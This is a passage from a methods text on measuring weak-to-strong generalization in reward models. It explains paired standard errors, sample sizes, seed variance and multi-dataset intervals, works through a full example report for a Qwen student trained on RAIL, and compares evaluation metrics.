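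5. Train the teacher, the source-gold model and the target-gold models, using the student's settings and number of seeds. Score the untrained strong model too, along with a simple rule such as always picking the shorter answer.
6. Test every model on every target and save the result for each pair. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a free software library for comparing models, uses a table with one row per model and test item. For reward models, the scores of both answers belong in it as well.
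7. Report every result with its uncertainty, and list the settings that the researchers tried and discarded.

### Sampling error on one test set

A test set is a sample of the pairs that the same prompts, answer writers and annotators could have produced. If a model has accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(a)=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 75% accuracy on HelpSteer3's 915 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from 72.2% to 77.8%.

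Comparing two such intervals wastes information when both models judged the same pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item. For a preference pair, the difference is +1 if only the student is right, −1 if only the teacher is right, and 0 otherwise. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, and $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy, then

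$$\text{SE}(\Delta)=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose two models score 75% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Treating their results as independent gives the difference a standard error of 2.0 points. The paired standard error, which accounts for both models being tested on the same preference pairs, is 1.5 points if exactly one model is right on 20% of pairs, and 1.0 if that share is 10%. Calculating it only requires keeping both models' results for each pair.

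McNemar's test uses the same information. The naive Llama student ranked about sixteen more HelpSteer3 pairs correctly than its teacher. Suppose the student alone was right on 100 pairs and the teacher alone on 84. If the two models were equally good, each of these 184 pairs would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 27% of the time, so the gain could easily be luck.

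These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. If several pairs share a prompt, a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group of related pairs before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(D_i-\Delta)\Big)^2},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference on pair $i$ and $c$ runs over the groups. In an example with real models, grouping reading questions by passage tripled the standard error of a model's score.

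Small test sets need a different method for computing confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model correctly judges all 20 pairs in a hand-built test, that formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, one of their recommended alternatives, runs from 84% to 100%.

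Adding more test pairs doesn't fix errors in the labels. This matters when an AI judge supplies the target labels, because a different judge or prompt might have produced different ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications. The problem gets worse as the test set grows, because the reported interval shrinks while the judge's errors remain.

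### How many pairs are enough?

If exactly one model is right on 20% of pairs, a one-point gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors only with about 7,700 pairs. Even then, a true gain of one point has only an even chance of passing the test, because the measured gain is as likely to be below one point as above it. To detect a true gain of $\delta$ 80% of the time, Miller's sample-size formula gives

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

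| True gain (points) | Pairs needed if $d$ = 10% | Pairs needed if $d$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 | 860 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 310 | 620 |

The six test sets that Le and colleagues used contain 9,468 pairs in total, and the largest has 2,332. None is large enough on its own to reliably detect a one-point gain.

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two models are equally good. To claim that a student lost nothing important on its source dataset, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept and check that the whole interval stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds before testing. On HelpSteer3 with $d$ at 20%, the interval extends 2.9 points each way, so researchers couldn't rule out a two-point loss even if the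 student scored exactly the same as its teacher.

### What extra seeds can fix

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts, one from which questions are in the test and one from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang found that the second part is usually larger when language models write answers, so averaging repeated runs makes the score much less noisy. A finished reward model normally gives an answer the same score every time, so rerunning it doesn't help, and researchers have to retrain it with a new seed instead.

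Averaging over seeds does not reduce the error from the choice of pairs. If seeds and the choice of pairs contribute equally to the variance when $d$ is 20%, the standard error on HelpSteer3 falls from 1.5 points with one seed to 1.2 with three, but more seeds cannot bring it below 1.0.

The formula for pairs also doesn't account for the effect of training seeds. An unlucky seed can make a student worse on many pairs at once, so its errors aren't independent. One check is to compare two students that differ only in their seeds, as if they came from different methods. If many more than 5% of such comparisons are significant, the error bars are too narrow for a claim about the training method. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses a similar null test on two samples from the same model. Wang tried the test with training seeds and found too many significant differences on one benchmark and too few on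 another.

### Two targets are a sample of two

NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A claim about new preference datasets generalizes further, because their prompts, answers and annotators may all be different, so the sample size for that claim is the number of datasets.

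The naive Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 5.79 points over its teacher on HelpSteer3 and 0.60 on Anthropic Helpful. The mean gain is 3.2 points, but with only two targets, the standard 95% interval for the average gain across datasets runs from −30 to +36. With six targets and the same spread, it would extend only 3.9 points either side of the mean. Both intervals assume that the targets are drawn at random from all preference datasets, but researchers use the ones they can get.

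If true gains vary between datasets with standard deviation $\tau$, and each measured gain has standard error $s$, the mean over $K$ targets has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{K}}.$$

With $\tau=2$, $s=1.2$ and two targets, this is 1.6 points. Making both test sets ten times larger reduces it only to 1.4, while adding two more targets of the original size reduces it to 1.2. Researchers who want to make a general claim should therefore usually spend their labelling budget on more datasets.

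### A complete report

The example is the naive Qwen student trained on RAIL, from the experiments by Le and colleagues. All accuracies are means over three seeds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The student beats its teacher on two other harmlessness datasets |
| Models | Teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, student with eight billion |
| Training data | 3,931 pairs with gold labels for the teacher, another 3,931 with weak labels for the student |
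| Settings | LoRA rank 16, learning rate 0.0002, three passes, final version, no target labels |
| Shift to Anthropic Harmless | Similar lengths; annotators simply chose between two answers |
| Shift to PKU-SafeRLHF | Prompts less than half as long, preferred answers about 75% longer; labels favour the safer answer |
| Missing | Results for each pair, the untrained strong model's accuracy, any measure of conflict between the labelling policies |

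| Accuracy (%) | RAIL (973 pairs) | Anthropic Harmless (2,298) | PKU-SafeRLHF (1,222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 89.31 | 67.75 | 91.24 |
| Student | 88.80 | 69.28 | 92.96 |
| Source-gold model | 91.98 | 69.58 | 95.34 |
| Target-gold model | – | 72.72 | 88.05 |
| Always picking the shorter answer | about 66 | about 57 | about 62 |

The last row assumes that the test pairs resemble the rest of each dataset. WRG is −0.51 points and PGR on RAIL is −19%. AOG is +1.53 on Anthropic Harmless and +1.72 on PKU-SafeRLHF, averaging +1.6. The net transfer scores on those datasets are +1.02 and +1.21, respectively.

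Without results for each pair, the paired standard errors can only be approximated. Wang found that on many benchmarks the standard error of the difference between two models is close to that of one model's own accuracy, so the narrower intervals below use the less accurate model's standard error. This may not work for preferences, because Wang's benchmarks measure correct answers. The wider intervals assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. They are probably too wide, because models tend to make errors on the same pairs.

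| Difference | Points | Narrower 95% interval | Wider 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student minus teacher, RAIL | −0.51 | −2.5 to +1.5 | −3.3 to +2.3 |
| Student minus teacher, Anthropic Harmless | +1.53 | −0.4 to +3.4 | −1.2 to +4.2 |
| Student minus teacher, PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.72 | +0.1 to +3.3 | −0.4 to +3.9 |
| Source-gold minus student, RAIL | +3.18 | +1.2 to +5.2 | +0.6 to +5.8 |
| Source-gold minus student, Anthropic Harmless | +0.30 | −1.6 to +2.2 | −2.4 to +3.0 |
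| Source-gold minus student, PKU-SafeRLHF | +2.38 | +0.9 to +3.8 | +0.5 to +4.2 |
| Target-gold minus student, Anthropic Harmless | +3.44 | +1.6 to +5.3 | +0.8 to +6.1 |
| Target-gold minus student, PKU-SafeRLHF | −4.91 | −6.7 to −3.1 | −7.2 to −2.6 |

The results don't establish the claim. The gain on Anthropic Harmless could be zero under either approximation. The gain on PKU-SafeRLHF is just distinguishable from zero under the narrower approximation, but not after adding the published variation between seeds.

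Testing two targets also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. Holm's correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It raises the p-value for PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.03 to 0.07. The correction matters even for large tests. When Chandrahas applied it to nine language models' scores on 14,042 exam questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant.

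Error bars based only on seeds would have given the opposite impression, with the two gains 2.9 and 3.7 standard errors above zero.

The loss of 0.51 points on RAIL amounts to about five pairs, so the difference between AOG and NTS is also within the noise. The source-gold model's leads over the student on RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF are more trustworthy, as is the target-gold model's lead on Anthropic Harmless. Weak labels therefore probably lowered this student's score by two or three points on two of the three datasets. The target-gold model's deficit on PKU-SafeRLHF is also too large to be sampling error, which supports the earlier suspicion about that dataset's training labels.

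Reporting the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two models was right, for each test set, could have shown whether sampling error might explain the gains. The gain on Anthropic Harmless would exceed 1.96 paired standard errors if that share was less than 14%, and the gain on PKU-SafeRLHF would do so if it was less than about 9%.

### Which metric for which question?

| Metric | Question | Baselines needed | How it fails |
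|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | How often does the student pick the preferred answer? | None | A hard dataset looks like a bad student |
| PGR | How much of the gain available from gold labels did the student get? | Teacher, source-gold | Explodes or changes sign when the gap is small or negative |
| WRG | Does the student beat its teacher on familiar data? | Teacher | Includes no new data |
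| AOG | Does the student beat its teacher on new data? | Teacher | Rises when the teacher does badly |
| NTS | Does the student gain on new data without losing on the source? | Teacher | Weighs the two equally without justification; noise lowers it |
| Target-ceiling gap | How far is the student from a model trained for the target? | Target-gold | Misleads if the target's training labels are poor or few |
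| Gold-transfer loss | What does training on a different dataset cost? | Source-gold, target-gold | Mixes poor learning with conflicting policies |
| Weak-label loss | What do weak labels cost on new data? | Source-gold | Stays small if the teacher is nearly as good as the source-gold model |
| Differential elicitation | What did training add to the strong model? | Untrained strong model, target-gold | Depends on how researchers question the untrained model |
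| Effective robustness | Is target accuracy higher than source accuracy predicts? | Dozens of gold-trained models | Depends on the choice of source test set |
| Worst-group accuracy | Does the student fail on one kind of pair? | None, but the pairs need group labels | Misses groups that nobody thought of |

Effective robustness is rarely practical for measuring gains this small. When Shi and colleagues used a single source test set to predict accuracy on one shifted test set, their predictions were off by an average of 2.2 points, even though they had fitted them to 148 image models. That error is about as large as the average naive student's gain over its teacher on new data.

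Every report should include target accuracy, AOG, WRG and weak-label loss. Together they show how good the student is, whether it improved on its teacher in each setting, and how much better it would have been to train on gold labels. Readers can calculate all four from the accuracies of the teacher, student and source-gold model on every dataset. The target-ceiling gap is worth adding if the target has enough reliable labels to train on.

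An evaluation should report the result on the worst target beside the mean, because a developer may need the reward model for exactly that kind of data. The Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 has a mean AOG of about +1.0 but loses 2.61 points on Anthropic Helpful. The International Network likewise suggests using mean accuracy to assess typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk.

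The lowest result across targets tends to be too low by chance, as with worst-group accuracy. A report should therefore name the worst target and give the interval for its result, so that others can retest it.

Testing an existing student on another dataset doesn't require training it further. For a thousand new pairs, the student and its teacher each score two thousand answers. Gold baselines take more compute because each one requires training the strong model again, ideally with several seeds. Le and colleagues report that their experiments took about 2,400 GPU-hours in total.

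Using every dataset as both a source and a target reduces the number of gold models to train, because the source-gold model for one dataset is also the target-gold model for transfers to it. Researchers who can train only one gold baseline should choose the source-gold model, because they can test it on every target, including ones they add later, whereas a target-gold model is a reference for only one target.
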